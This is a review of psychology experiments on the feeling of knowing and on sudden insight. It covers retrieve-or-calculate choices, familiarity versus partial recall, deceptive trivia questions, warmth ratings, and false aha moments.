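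The model accounted for 85% of the variation in individual people's choices in Reder and Ritter's second experiment, and for 82% on the switched problems. This is partly because Schunn and colleagues fitted a separate threshold, from 30 to 200, to each person. When they kept the thresholds but shuffled the model's predictions between trials, the shuffled predictions still accounted for 54%. In a stricter test, they applied the model to their own first experiment, changing only the settings specific to each person, and it accounted for 69% of the variation overall and 49% on the rarely answered problems. They accept that other kinds of memory model could also fit the data.

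### Brain signals before the choice

If the feeling comes from recognising the problem, it should begin very early. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, tested this with electrodes on the scalp. They averaged the voltage over many trials, which removes most of the unrelated activity and leaves the brain's typical response to seeing a problem.

Thirty-five people did a version of the task in which they had two seconds to type a retrieved answer. Nine never retrieved a correct answer in time, and technical problems ruled out another seven, leaving 19 for the main analysis. These 19 chose about as accurately as people had in 1992, with a d-prime of 2.17 compared with 2.04.

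For problems that people had seen 11 to 20 times, the voltage was higher when they went on to retrieve the answer correctly than when they chose to calculate. The difference appeared between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem, over the front and middle of the head, and again between 300 and 550 milliseconds, over the middle.

Earlier research had linked familiarity to signals at about 300 to 500 milliseconds and recalling details to signals at about 400 to 800 milliseconds. A difference that begins around 200 milliseconds is therefore surprisingly early for familiarity and even harder to explain as a partly retrieved answer. Paynter and colleagues suggest that the first signal reflects how easily the brain processes the problem visually, and that the second reflects the activation of the problem's node.

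Two of their other results fit this account less well. When people chose "retrieve" and then failed, the voltage did not differ reliably from trials on which they chose to calculate. If the signal were the familiarity that leads people to choose "retrieve", it should have appeared on those failed trials too. Paynter and colleagues also remark that the signals predicted whether people could retrieve the answer better than people's own choices did, which is closer to what we would expect from an early read. But people averaged fewer than five failed retrievals each, all on problems of medium familiarity, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in voltage. On some of those trials, people may also have been gambling for the 50 points without any feeling of knowing.

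In the main group, both signals grew as problems became more familiar, but there was no reliable growth in the nine people who never retrieved an answer in time. (The paper also gives their number as seven, but its statistics fit nine.) Paynter and colleagues infer that these people lacked the signal that normally prompts an attempt at retrieval. Schunn and colleagues had instead given some people in their model a rule never to retrieve for a particular operator.

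The signal could be absent in these nine people for other reasons. They saw the problems as often as everyone else, so if the signal depended only on how often someone had seen a problem, it should have grown in them as well. Perhaps they paid little attention, so the problems never became familiar. Or perhaps the signal depends partly on having learned the answer, in which case its absence results from not knowing the answer and is not evidence about what prompts retrieval. The groups may also not have differed. An effect that is significant in 19 people but not in nine may be the same size in both, and Paynter and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

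The main result has a similar problem. Paynter and colleagues compared retrieved and calculated problems "of similar familiarity", but those problems had been shown anywhere from 11 to 20 times, which is a wide range. People were probably more likely to retrieve the answer on the 20th showing than on the 11th, and the signals grew with familiarity anyway. The study shows that the brain responds differently within about 200 milliseconds to problems that people will answer from memory, but it can't show whether that difference comes from the question or the answer.

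### Ordinary sums and round numbers

According to Mckenzie-Kerr, by 2007 nobody outside Reder's group had published a replication of the finding that people can choose both quickly and accurately. In *Metamemory in strategy selection*, Mckenzie-Kerr and Macken (2006) tried the task with ordinary addition. Instead of making problems familiar through practice, they relied on the familiarity that numbers already have from everyday life. People chose "retrieve" more often for familiar problems, but the familiarity of the answer made no difference.

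Mckenzie-Kerr describes an experiment in which 24 students saw 64 sums such as 23 + 29 and were not paid for points. They chose "retrieve" for 16% to 17% of the sums with less familiar numbers and for 25% to 32% of those with more familiar numbers. The result held when another 24 students only made the choice and never gave an answer, so it did not depend on learning answers during the experiment.

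This supports Reder's account, with two reservations. The size of the answer explained the choices about as well as the familiarity of the problem did (46% of the variation against 44%), and small numbers also tend to be familiar ones. An effect of size could mean that people were judging how hard the sum was, with no help from memory of having seen it. It would not mean that they had glimpsed the answer, because they can judge its rough size from the two numbers.

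The choices were also less accurate than in the earlier experiments. After choosing "retrieve", the students took between 3.6 and 4 seconds to answer, which suggests they were mostly calculating. They took only slightly longer after choosing "calculate", and the difference was not statistically significant.

In another experiment, students chose "retrieve" for 83% of sums in which both numbers were multiples of 10, such as 20 + 50, but for 57% of sums in which both ended in 5, such as 25 + 55. Mckenzie-Kerr's analysis suggests that familiarity does not explain this difference. Someone who sees two zeros knows that the sum will be easy, whether or not they have seen the sum before. The activation model does not include such a cue, since its choices depend on how active a problem's node is.

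Some of the students admitted afterwards that they had chosen "retrieve" for sums like 35 + 45 and then done three quick additions (30 + 40, 5 + 5 and 70 + 10). They correctly expected a quick answer but were wrong about how they would get it. For ordinary sums, choosing "retrieve" may reflect little more than a feeling that the sum will be easy. That feeling can be accurate even when the person has no stored answer and hasn't started calculating.

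### When familiarity and knowledge grow together

In most of these trials, as in everyday life, people knew best the answers to the problems they had seen most, so a judgement based on familiarity can reach a d-prime of 2. This accuracy depends on the mix of problems. If half the problems had switched operators, people relying on familiarity would have been wrong much more often.

The switched and rarely answered problems show that familiarity with a question can produce a feeling of knowing without the answer, but the answer may still contribute to that feeling when a person does know it. For a practised problem such as 23 × 27, familiarity and partial recall of 621 would both make a person more likely to choose "retrieve", so we can't tell from the choice alone how much each contributed.

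The 850-millisecond deadline only helps rule out a finished retrieval when the problems are newly learned. Mckenzie-Kerr cites a study of single-digit addition in which people began 57% of their answers within 750 milliseconds and 73% within 900. With such well-practised facts, many people would have the answer before the deadline, and a "retrieve" choice might well reflect a finished retrieval. Even for harder problems, the experimenters had no independent record of when retrieval finished. They recorded when people began to speak or finished typing, which may be some time after the answer came to mind.

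The scoring scheme also makes the choices hard to interpret as feelings. In Schunn and colleagues' first experiment, people who chose to calculate a product got it right about 90% of the time, so that choice was worth about 4.5 points on average. A correct retrieval was worth 50. To earn the most points, people should therefore have chosen "retrieve" whenever they had more than about a 9% chance of success, which is far from feeling certain. In the second experiment, the success rate on the switched problems was below even a lenient threshold. A correct retrieval there earned 25 points, so it was worth trying with a chance of about 18% or more, but people succeeded only about 3% of the time.

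Finally, people make these choices before they have searched for the answer. Someone who has spent a minute failing to recall a name may have fragments of it to judge by, as Koriat did with the W and the N. Even then, making the words of a question more familiar can also raise the feeling of knowing.

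## Experiments on judgements after failed recall

Someone who has learned the word pair "lantern–river" may later be unable to recall "river" when shown "lantern", but still feel that they would recognise it. An experimenter could try to strengthen this feeling by making either the cue or the answer more familiar. If the feeling came from detecting the stored answer, making the answer more familiar should strengthen it at least as much as making the cue more familiar.

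Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but Not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested the effects of showing people the cue or the answer in advance. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, seeing the cue raised people's feeling of knowing for answers they had failed to recall, but seeing the answer generally did not.

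Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993), in *The Cue-Familiarity Heuristic in Metacognition*, had people learn two lists of word pairs. Some cues appeared in both lists, so a person might learn "lantern–river" and then "lantern–doctor". When people failed to recall an answer from the second list, they had a stronger feeling of knowing if its cue had also been in the first list. Repeating the answer words across the lists had no such effect.

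These results fit the cue-familiarity hypothesis, but a familiar cue may also bring more to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments, people gave more answers, both right and wrong, to the familiar cues. They also describe a study in which people felt more sure that they would recognise the capital of a US state if they had just seen the names of other cities in that state. The state might have seemed more familiar, or the names of its cities might have come to mind more easily.

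### What a failed search leaves behind

According to the accessibility hypothesis Koriat set out in 1993, people judge whether they know something by starting to search their memory for it. Even a failed search turns up bits of information, such as a first letter, a similar name or a memory of where they read it. The more that turns up, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. In effect, people use the current search to predict whether a later one will succeed.

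Others had suggested that the feeling comes from partly recalling the answer. In a 1973 experiment by Blake, people memorised strings of three letters. The share who felt they would recognise a string rose from 32% when they recalled none of its letters to 73% when they recalled two. Blake made everyone write down three letters but counted only the correct ones. Koriat objects that the partial-recall explanation is circular, because it assumes people can tell which of their letters are correct. If they can't, wrong letters should also raise the feeling.

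Koriat had 30 students memorise strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second, and the students then spent 18 seconds naming colours so that they couldn't rehearse it. They then reported as many letters as they could remember. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled the points for that string, so they had a reason to leave out guesses. They then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it out from eight options.

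| Letters reported | Average rating | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The ratings rose with the number of letters reported, whether or not the letters were correct. Among reports with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had a higher average rating in 19 of 20 comparisons, but lower recognition in 15 of the 20. Over all the trials, though, reports with more wrong letters mostly had lower ratings, because wrong letters usually took the place of correct ones.

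On two trials, a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the ratings for these trials averaged 90. In both cases, the student's search had finished and returned a complete answer, but that answer was the string from the previous trial.

Ratings based on the number of letters were still accurate overall, because 88.8% of the letters people reported were correct. The total number of letters therefore correlated strongly with the number of correct letters (.83) and not at all with the number of wrong ones (.00). Generally, someone who has learned a name is more likely to recall part of it than part of some other name, and someone who hasn't learned it usually recalls nothing. So people can judge their knowledge fairly well even if they have no way to check whether what comes to mind is right.

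Koriat also asked whether people knew anything about their memories that an observer could not work out from the letters they reported. The students' ratings predicted recognition no better than a count of those letters did. Gamma between the ratings and recognition was .55, while an observer who predicted success whenever a student reported at least three letters would have got .58. In a second experiment, with 24 students and strings of five letters, gamma was .47 for the ratings and .56 for the letters.

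They did have some sense of whether their letters were right. When they reported four letters, their average rating was 89 if all four were correct and 82 if at least one was wrong. Koriat attributes this to how quickly the letters came to mind. In the second experiment, people began their report sooner when all their letters were correct. With the number of letters held constant, they also gave higher ratings when they started quickly than when they started slowly (43 compared with 39). Koriat's explanation seems plausible, but a well-stored string would presumably also come to mind quickly, so the result doesn't rule out some direct sense of how strong the memory is.

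Partial information about a word's meaning can also go with a stronger feeling of knowing. In a third experiment, 24 students learned Hebrew translations for 48 made-up "Somali" words. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or something bad, or decline to say. Their average rating was 50 when they said "good" or "bad" and were right, 47 when they were wrong, and 35 when they declined. The ratings hardly predicted recognition in this experiment, since people recognised 61% of the words they had rated above their own median and 57% of the rest.

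Most of the evidence from the letter strings has two weaknesses. First, a rating given after reporting all four letters is closer to confidence than to a feeling of knowing, although the pattern remained when Koriat excluded perfectly recalled strings. Second, someone who has just reported three letters may feel obliged to give a higher rating than someone who has reported one.

### The capital of Australia

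Many people asked for the capital of Australia think of Sydney. The question is deceptive, meaning that it brings more wrong answers than right ones to most people's minds. If the accessibility hypothesis is right, people who think of Sydney should feel that they know the answer at least as strongly as they would for a question they could answer correctly.

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 36 psychology students 95 general-knowledge questions, many of them deceptive, with one-word answers. For each question, the students wrote down an answer if they had one and, either way, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer out of four, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. Afterwards they took the multiple-choice test.

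Each question received two scores, the percentage of students who answered it and the percentage of those answers that were right. For example, 14 students answered the question about the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so it scored 39% and 0%. Only six answered the question about Bob Dylan's original surname, but all said Zimmerman, so it scored 17% and 100%. On average, 46% of students answered a question, and 54% of the answers to it were right.

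The students gave an average chance of 95% after a correct answer, 84% after a wrong answer and 59% after leaving a blank. So a wrong answer felt much more like a right answer than like no answer. Students who left a question blank also gave a higher chance when many other students had answered it. This was still true when Koriat compared two sets of 37 questions whose answers were right equally often. In the multiple-choice test, the students who had left blanks did not do reliably better on one set than on the other.

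Students' stated chances predicted recognition reasonably well over all 95 questions (gamma = .49), but gamma was .69 for the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers and −.05 for the 37 that drew mostly wrong ones. The other six drew equal numbers of each. When Koriat counted only the questions students had left blank, the figures were .50 and −.05. On the deceptive questions where students felt surest, they put their chances at 94% on average but picked the right answer 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

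If people feel surer when they have more incorrect information, gamma for the deceptive questions should have been clearly negative. Koriat suggests that a few well-informed people hid this effect. Someone who has lived in Canberra has a strong feeling of knowing about Australia's capital and picks the right answer, while someone thinking of Sydney and its harbour may feel just as sure and pick the wrong one.

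In a second experiment, Koriat gave 30 other students only five seconds per question and told them not to search for the answer. The multiple-choice test now had two options, and for the ordinary and deceptive questions the wrong option was a common wrong answer from the first experiment (like "Canberra or Sydney?"). The ordinary and deceptive questions had drawn about equally many answers in the first experiment. A third set consisted of questions that hardly anyone tries to answer. Leaving out the few trials on which students wrote an answer, the results were:

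| Type of question | Average stated chance | Recognised | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (37) | 76.1% | 73.3% | .31 |
| Deceptive (37) | 76.4% | 43.9% | −.18 |
| Rarely answered (36) | 58.7% | 45.1% | .02 |

The students felt equally sure about the ordinary and deceptive questions, although they did far better on the ordinary ones. They did about as badly on the deceptive questions as on the rarely answered ones, but felt much surer about the deceptive ones. For 24 of the 30 students, the correlation between feeling and accuracy on the deceptive questions was negative, so they were more likely to be wrong when they felt surer.

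The reversal is real but small, and depends partly on the test. Someone whose feeling came from thinking of Sydney would find Sydney among the options. If the options had been Canberra and Perth, they might have worked out the answer by elimination. The short time limit may also have mattered. In a third experiment, with 18 students, Koriat kept the two-option test but allowed 30 seconds of searching, and the reversal for deceptive questions was no longer reliable.

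Disagreement among the wrong answers made no difference to the stated chances. Some deceptive questions had drawn no more than three different wrong answers in the first experiment, and others had drawn up to nine. The average stated chance in the second experiment was about 78% for both kinds of question. Someone weighing the evidence should feel less sure when Sydney, Melbourne and Perth all seem possible, but this doesn't seem to affect quick feelings.

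### Are the fragments really there?

The first two experiments did not record what came to mind when a student left a question blank. Koriat assumed that a question many people answer also leaves more fragments in the minds of those who can't answer it. The third experiment tested this by having students write down any letters, similar-sounding words or other clues when they failed to recall an answer.

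Students listed an average of 0.38 clues for both ordinary and deceptive questions and 0.17 for rarely answered ones, the pattern Koriat predicted. Their clues were more often right for ordinary questions than for deceptive ones. They put their chances at 70% on average when they listed a clue and 59% when they listed none.

But an average of 0.38 means that students listed nothing for at least six in ten of their failures. Even when they listed nothing, they felt surer about the ordinary and deceptive questions than about the rarely answered ones. Koriat explains this by suggesting that many clues are too vague to write down. A supporter of cue familiarity could reply that no clues are needed, because people have heard more about Australia than about the subjects of the rarely answered questions.

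Koriat argues that familiarity can't explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate for some questions and misleading for others, but it could do so indirectly. Someone who has heard a lot about Australia is also more likely to have heard of Sydney, so familiarity could make them both surer that they know the capital and more likely to choose Sydney by mistake.

Some of the wrong clues, like Koriat's W and N, were correct clues to a different word. In 19 cases, a student failed to answer, listed clues, chose the wrong option and said it was the word they had been looking for. Their clues matched that word 51% of the time, whereas clues from such cases matched the correct answer only 31% of the time.

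### Familiarity first, fragments later

When the experimenters asked Israeli students which US state Yale University is in, 42% gave an answer and none of them was right. They named nine states. Those who left it blank put their chances of recognising the answer at 45%, but only 8% of them did. Another group was asked where the College of William and Mary is. They gave no answers and had little feeling of knowing, although the question has the same 50 possible answers. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that people went through the states only for Yale, because its name was familiar enough to make a search seem worthwhile.

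They turn this into an account that combines the two hypotheses in sequence:

1. The question seems familiar or unfamiliar, which produces a quick feeling of knowing. If it seems very unfamiliar, the person may say "don't know" straight away.
2. If it seems familiar enough, the person searches their memory. The amount of information that comes to mind, and how easily it comes, then raises or lowers the feeling.
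3. Later still, the person may consider what the information actually says and reason about whether they are likely to know the answer.

To test this, they wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same two questions about *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is the more familiar ballet, and most people can name more composers than choreographers. If familiarity is needed to start the search, the number of possible answers should matter mainly for *Swan Lake*.

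Forty students put their chances at 49% on average for questions with a familiar name and 33% for those with an unfamiliar one. The averages were 45% for large categories, such as composers, and 38% for small ones, with most of the difference in the questions with familiar names. The students recognised 28% of the answers, when guessing would have got 25%, so they knew almost none of them. The pattern also held for eight sets of questions to which nobody had recalled a correct answer, so people were probably not detecting answers in memory.

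Having more possible answers made people feel surer, even though it should be harder to find the right composer among many than the right choreographer among a few. The accessibility hypothesis predicts this, since it says that people respond to how much comes to mind, whether or not it helps. But composers are also a more familiar subject than choreographers, so familiarity could explain some of the effect of category size.

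The evidence for the order of the stages is weaker. In the next experiment, 60 students decided whether to bet a point on getting each question right later. Half of them decided as soon as they had read the question, in about 2.2 seconds on average, and half had to wait 10 seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot expected the number of possible answers to matter little in the quick decisions, but it mattered nearly as much as in the slow ones:

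| Share of questions bet on | Decided at once | Decided after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar name | 22% | 28% |
| Large category | 48% | 57% |
| Small category | 35% | 40% |

Another 20 students were pressed to respond even faster and took about 1.7 seconds. They still bet on 55% of the questions with large categories and 48% of those with small ones.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot respond by dividing accessibility into associations that come to mind automatically while a person reads the question and associations that come only from a deliberate search. They propose that only the second kind depends on familiarity. Category size did matter more for familiar names in the slow decisions, and this interaction was not significant in the quick decisions. But the difference between the quick and slow groups was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish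 that the two kinds of decision work differently.

In a 1997 study of the names of imaginary animals, Schwartz and Smith had found the opposite interaction for the tip-of-the-tongue state, with more information about an animal mattering only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot say the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Their results give stronger support to the claim that familiarity and accessibility both affect the feeling than to any particular account of when each does so.

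### The best case for trace access

None of this proves that people cannot detect a stored answer. A supporter of trace access could say that the monitor works for someone who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, because their memory contains an entry for the capital, even though the entry is wrong. This defence works for mistaken beliefs but is less convincing for Yale, where students who couldn't name any state still put their chances of recognising the right one at 45%.

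Koriat cites a 1986 study by Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues in which a person's own feeling of knowing was a better predictor of what they would recognise than the group's average feeling. People evidently use personal information that the group average leaves out. This information could come from a stored trace, but it could also come from their familiarity with the topic or the particular fragments they recall.

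The most direct evidence for trace access comes from Yaniv and Meyer (1987), in *Activation and Metacognition of Inaccessible Stored Information*. They read people definitions of rare words and asked for the words. When people couldn't recall a word, they rated how strongly they felt that they knew it. Later, they did a lexical decision task, in which they saw strings of letters and decided as quickly as possible whether each was a real word. Some of the strings were the words they had failed to recall. People recognised these as words faster when they had felt more strongly that they knew them.

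Yaniv and Meyer proposed that the failed search partly activated the word in memory, too weakly for the person to say it but strongly enough to produce a feeling of knowing. They suggested that this activation then lasted and made the word easier to recognise. If so, the feeling would come from the answer and not just from the question or stray fragments.

Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They then had people make the lexical decisions before seeing any of the definitions. People were still faster to recognise the words that later gave them a strong feeling of knowing, even though they had not yet searched for those words, so the search could not have activated them.

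Connor and colleagues proposed that familiarity with the topic explains both results. Someone who knows about sailing will recognise "sextant" quickly and also feel that they ought to know the name of an instrument for measuring the angle of the sun. This makes the speed of lexical decisions poor evidence that failed searches leave activation behind, though they may still do so.

Even if Yaniv and Meyer were right, the partly activated word would be an intermediate result. The person would be responding to the right answer, but retrieval would not have finished, since they still couldn't say it.

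### Déjà vu and the next turn

A sense of familiarity can also make people feel that they know what will happen next. Cleary and Claxton (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, showed people video tours of virtual places and later showed them tours of new places, some of which had the same layout as an earlier one but looked different. Each new tour stopped just before a turn, and people said whether they were having déjà vu, whether they felt they knew which way the tour would go, and which way they thought it would go.

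People had déjà vu more often in places with the same layout as one they had toured earlier but couldn't recall. During déjà vu, they also felt more strongly that they knew the next turn. But their predictions were no better than chance, even when the new route followed the old one. On those routes they had seen the turn before, so they could in principle have retrieved the answer from memory. If the feeling had come from early access to that answer, they should have chosen the right direction more than half the time.

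## Experiments on problem solving and sudden insight

Someone solving an unfamiliar puzzle has to work out the answer rather than recall it. A feeling of being close to the answer might therefore come from sensing how far the work has progressed, but it can't come from detecting an answer already stored in memory.

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) gave students what psychologists call an insight problem. A prisoner in a tower has a rope half long enough to reach the ground. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he splits the rope lengthwise. Anyone who pictures him cutting across it gets stuck, because tying those pieces together would make the rope no longer than before.

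The students also had to factorise 16y² − 40yz + 25z², a problem in which they could see their progress. The first term is the square of 4y, the last is the square of 5z, and the middle term fits (4y − 5z)².

### Getting warmer

Metcalfe had already published two papers on insight problems in 1986. In one of them, *Feeling of knowing in memory and problem solving*, people ranked insight problems by how likely they thought they were to solve each one. They also ranked trivia questions they had just failed to answer by how likely they thought they were to remember each answer later. The rankings predicted success on the trivia questions but not on the insight problems.

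In *Premonitions of insight predict impending error*, people worked on insight problems and anagrams and rated every 10 seconds how close they felt to the solution, a measure psychologists call warmth ratings. On 78% of the problems that people got right, the ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the answer. The ratings were more likely to climb gradually before wrong answers.

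Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, summarise the same study slightly differently, saying that 76% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones came with a sudden jump in warmth. By those figures, a gradual climb preceded about 24% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, so observing one doubled the odds that the next answer would be wrong.

*Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) points out that Metcalfe's solvers often felt very warm about answers that were plausible, inelegant and wrong. Someone stuck on the rope problem might wonder whether the rope stretches, and then whether the prisoner could drop the last few metres. Each idea may seem a little better than the one before, so their warmth rises as they become more willing to settle for one. The right answer is not an improved version of any of these ideas, so no series of gradually better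 ideas leads up to it.

Metcalfe and Wiebe tested whether warmth also rises before correct answers to routine problems. Their first experiment compared insight problems with multi-step puzzles, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water using four containers. Every 15 seconds, people marked how close they felt to a solution on a line from "cold" to "hot". Nineteen of the 26 volunteers gave usable ratings. In the second experiment, which used algebra as the routine task, 39 of 73 students gave usable ratings.

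In both experiments, warmth ratings rose more for the routine problems, but the difference was modest. In the second, gamma between the steepness of the rise and the type of problem was .35, so the algebra problem had the steeper rise in about two-thirds of untied pairs.

Before they started work, the students in the second experiment also ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them, and gave a probability for each. The results for the 48 students with usable predictions were:

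| | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of success | 59% | 73% |
| Actually solved | 34% | 55% |
| Gamma between a student's own ranking and success | .08 | .40 |
| Gamma between the whole group's success rates and the student's success | .77 | .60 |

The insight problems clearly differed in difficulty, because the group's results predicted quite well which ones a given student would solve. But the students themselves could not tell which ones these would be. (Each student's own results made up about 2% of the group's, which inflates the last row slightly.)

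Metcalfe and Wiebe analysed warmth ratings only for problems that people solved correctly, so we can't tell whether a student who gives a high warmth rating halfway through an algebra problem is likely to get it right. They also propose defining insight problems as those on which warmth stays flat until the answer comes. This would be a convenient way to sort problems, but it would make it true by definition that insight arrives without warning.

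The researchers also had no measure of progress apart from the warmth ratings, so a solver whose ratings stayed flat may have been making no progress, or making progress they couldn't sense.

### Sensing that a puzzle has an answer

*Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (Bowers, Regehr and colleagues, 1990) reports evidence that people can make progress on a problem without noticing it. Participants saw two groups of three words. The words in one group went with a fourth word, as "crab", "pine" and "sauce" go with "apple", and the words in the other group had nothing in common. Participants tried to find the fourth word. When they couldn't, they guessed which group had one, and they were right more often than chance would predict.

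In another task, people saw up to 15 clues one at a time, all associated with the same word, and wrote down a guess after each clue. For example, "red", "nut" and "bowl" were clues to "fruit". The guesses tended to become more closely associated with the answer before people found it. By this measure, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels, progress was fairly gradual.

Bowers and colleagues explain this by activation spreading through memory. "Crab", "pine" and "sauce" each activate many words a little, but "apple" receives activation from all three. This may be too little to bring "apple" to mind but enough to make the three words seem to belong together. If so, people are responding to an early trace of the answer. Alternatively, they might notice that the words fit together without activating "apple" at all. In both cases, the sense that the puzzle has an answer comes from an intermediate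 result and is informative.

These findings are compatible with Metcalfe's. People in the word task had to tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones, whereas Metcalfe's problems all had solutions, and people had to predict which problems they would solve. The problems also differ in how useful early work is. Every word in the apple puzzle is a clue to the answer, but someone who begins the rope problem by picturing a cut across the rope is moving away from the answer.

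According to Ackerman and Thompson (2017), whenever people face a problem, they first judge whether they can solve it, and they give up if they think they can't.

### Solutions that arrive all at once

In a 1908 lecture, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sudden insight of his own. He had been studying what he called Fuchsian functions and had put the work aside for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check this, but he felt completely certain and went on with his conversation. When he got home to Caen, he checked the result and it was right.

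Poincaré added that this kind of certainty is usually reliable but had often deceived him. It was just as vivid when it was wrong, and he discovered the error only when he tried to write the proof. He had noticed this especially with ideas that came to him while he was half asleep in bed.

He was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, so the details may not be exact. But the admission is useful because most such stories come from people whose idea worked. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, quote the mathematician Yitang Zhang, who "immediately realized that it would work" and then spent months proving a result about prime numbers. Like Poincaré, Zhang was certain after he had found the idea but before he had finished the proof.

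In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) tested whether people are right to trust such moments. In four experiments, people had about 15 seconds to solve each puzzle and then said whether they had found the answer suddenly or step by step. One experiment used word puzzles like the one about "apple". It had 38 participants, according to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?*

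More than 400 people did three kinds of word puzzle in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, with a similar result. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct:

| Puzzle | Study | Sudden insight | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words, one link | Salvi and colleagues | 94% | 78% |
| Scrambled pictures | Salvi and colleagues | 78% | 42% |
| Three words, one link | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 63% | 38% |
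| LocBond | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 63% | 34% |
| TriBond | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 38% | 19% |

Answers that came by insight were more accurate in every comparison. But their accuracy ranged from 38% to 94%, so people can't judge how likely they are to be right from the feeling of insight alone. The advantage may not extend to every kind of problem. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) cites a collection of studies that found mostly large effects. The researchers who compiled it could not reproduce the advantage with their own visuo-spatial puzzles.

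Salvi and colleagues suggest that insight is more accurate than step-by-step thinking because a solution enters awareness only when the unconscious work on it is complete. People who work step by step can see their partial results, so they can stop early and guess. If this were right, a feeling of insight would be a sign that a computation had finished.

Their evidence is that when people failed to solve a puzzle by the deadline, those who relied more on insight tended to give no answer, while those who relied more on analysis tended to give a wrong one. Otto also reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 34% of the answers given to the word puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones. Most of the late errors came from people who said they had worked step by step.

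This fits the hypothesis, but the way people labelled their answers could explain it more simply. They had only two labels, insight and analysis, and chose one after they had an answer. Someone who made a desperate guess at 14 seconds would be unlikely to call it an insight, so the guess would be counted as analysis and lower that category's accuracy. Someone whose answer obviously fitted might be more likely to call it an insight, however they had reached it. Neither effect requires the unconscious work to have finished.

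### False insights

Wrong answers can feel like insights too. Danek and Wiley had 70 students watch videos of magic tricks and work out how the magician did them. For each solution, the students rated the strength of their aha moment from 0 to 100, without being told whether they were right.

Correct solutions had an average rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions (37%) were rated above 66.5. If about half of the 654 correct solutions were too, then roughly 330 correct solutions and 417 wrong ones came with a strong aha moment. So a student who had one was probably still more likely to be wrong than right, although their chance of being right was about 44%, compared with 37% across all solutions.

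Danek and Wiley counted a solution as wrong if it left out a key element, so some of the false insights were partly right. They had also told the students that an aha moment involves being fairly confident of the solution without checking it, so it's not surprising that strong aha ratings went with high confidence.

Grimmer and colleagues worked out how to produce false insights. They had 150 students study a list of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram looked very much like "gardener" but was a scrambled version of "endanger", which has one more N and one fewer R. Students gave a wrong answer and reported an aha moment on 37% of trials with misleading anagrams of this kind, compared with 7% to 9% of trials with other anagrams.

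The false insights felt almost as strong as the correct ones, with average intensities of 5.8 and 6.1 out of 10. An answer that comes to mind easily can feel right even when it is wrong, as fragments can in a failed memory search. The students had finished searching for an answer but had not checked every letter.

People can have an aha moment without finding the answer themselves. In *How Difficult Was It?*, people reported one after 56% of their correct answers and 16% of their wrong ones. When they failed to find the solution and then saw it, they reported one about 60% of the time. Perhaps the feeling comes from seeing that an answer fits, regardless of its source. If so, it would indicate at most that a quick check had succeeded.

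But aha moments also occur when there is little to check. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (2026), Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues had people solve word puzzles and also name members of categories, a task with many acceptable answers. People's aha moments were about as strong when they named category members as when they solved puzzles. An idea coming to mind suddenly may be enough to cause an aha moment.

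### Crediting the feeling to the wrong thing

If people can't tell where a feeling of insight comes from, they might attach it to an unrelated idea. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested this on 300 people with 26 statements that each contained a scrambled word. Half of the statements were false. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a “dark side”*, gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea", which is false because the islands belong to Australia, not Indonesia. People had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, and then rated how true the statement was.

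People rated statements as truer when they had solved an anagram, whether or not the statements were true. The effect was strongest when they also reported an aha moment.

One computation unscrambles "idnionsea" and finishes with the correct answer, "Indonesia". A second would work out whether the Cocos Islands belong to Indonesia, but many people probably never carry it out. Even so, they seem to treat the feeling of insight from the first as evidence about the second. If that feeling signals that a computation has finished, it doesn't identify which one.

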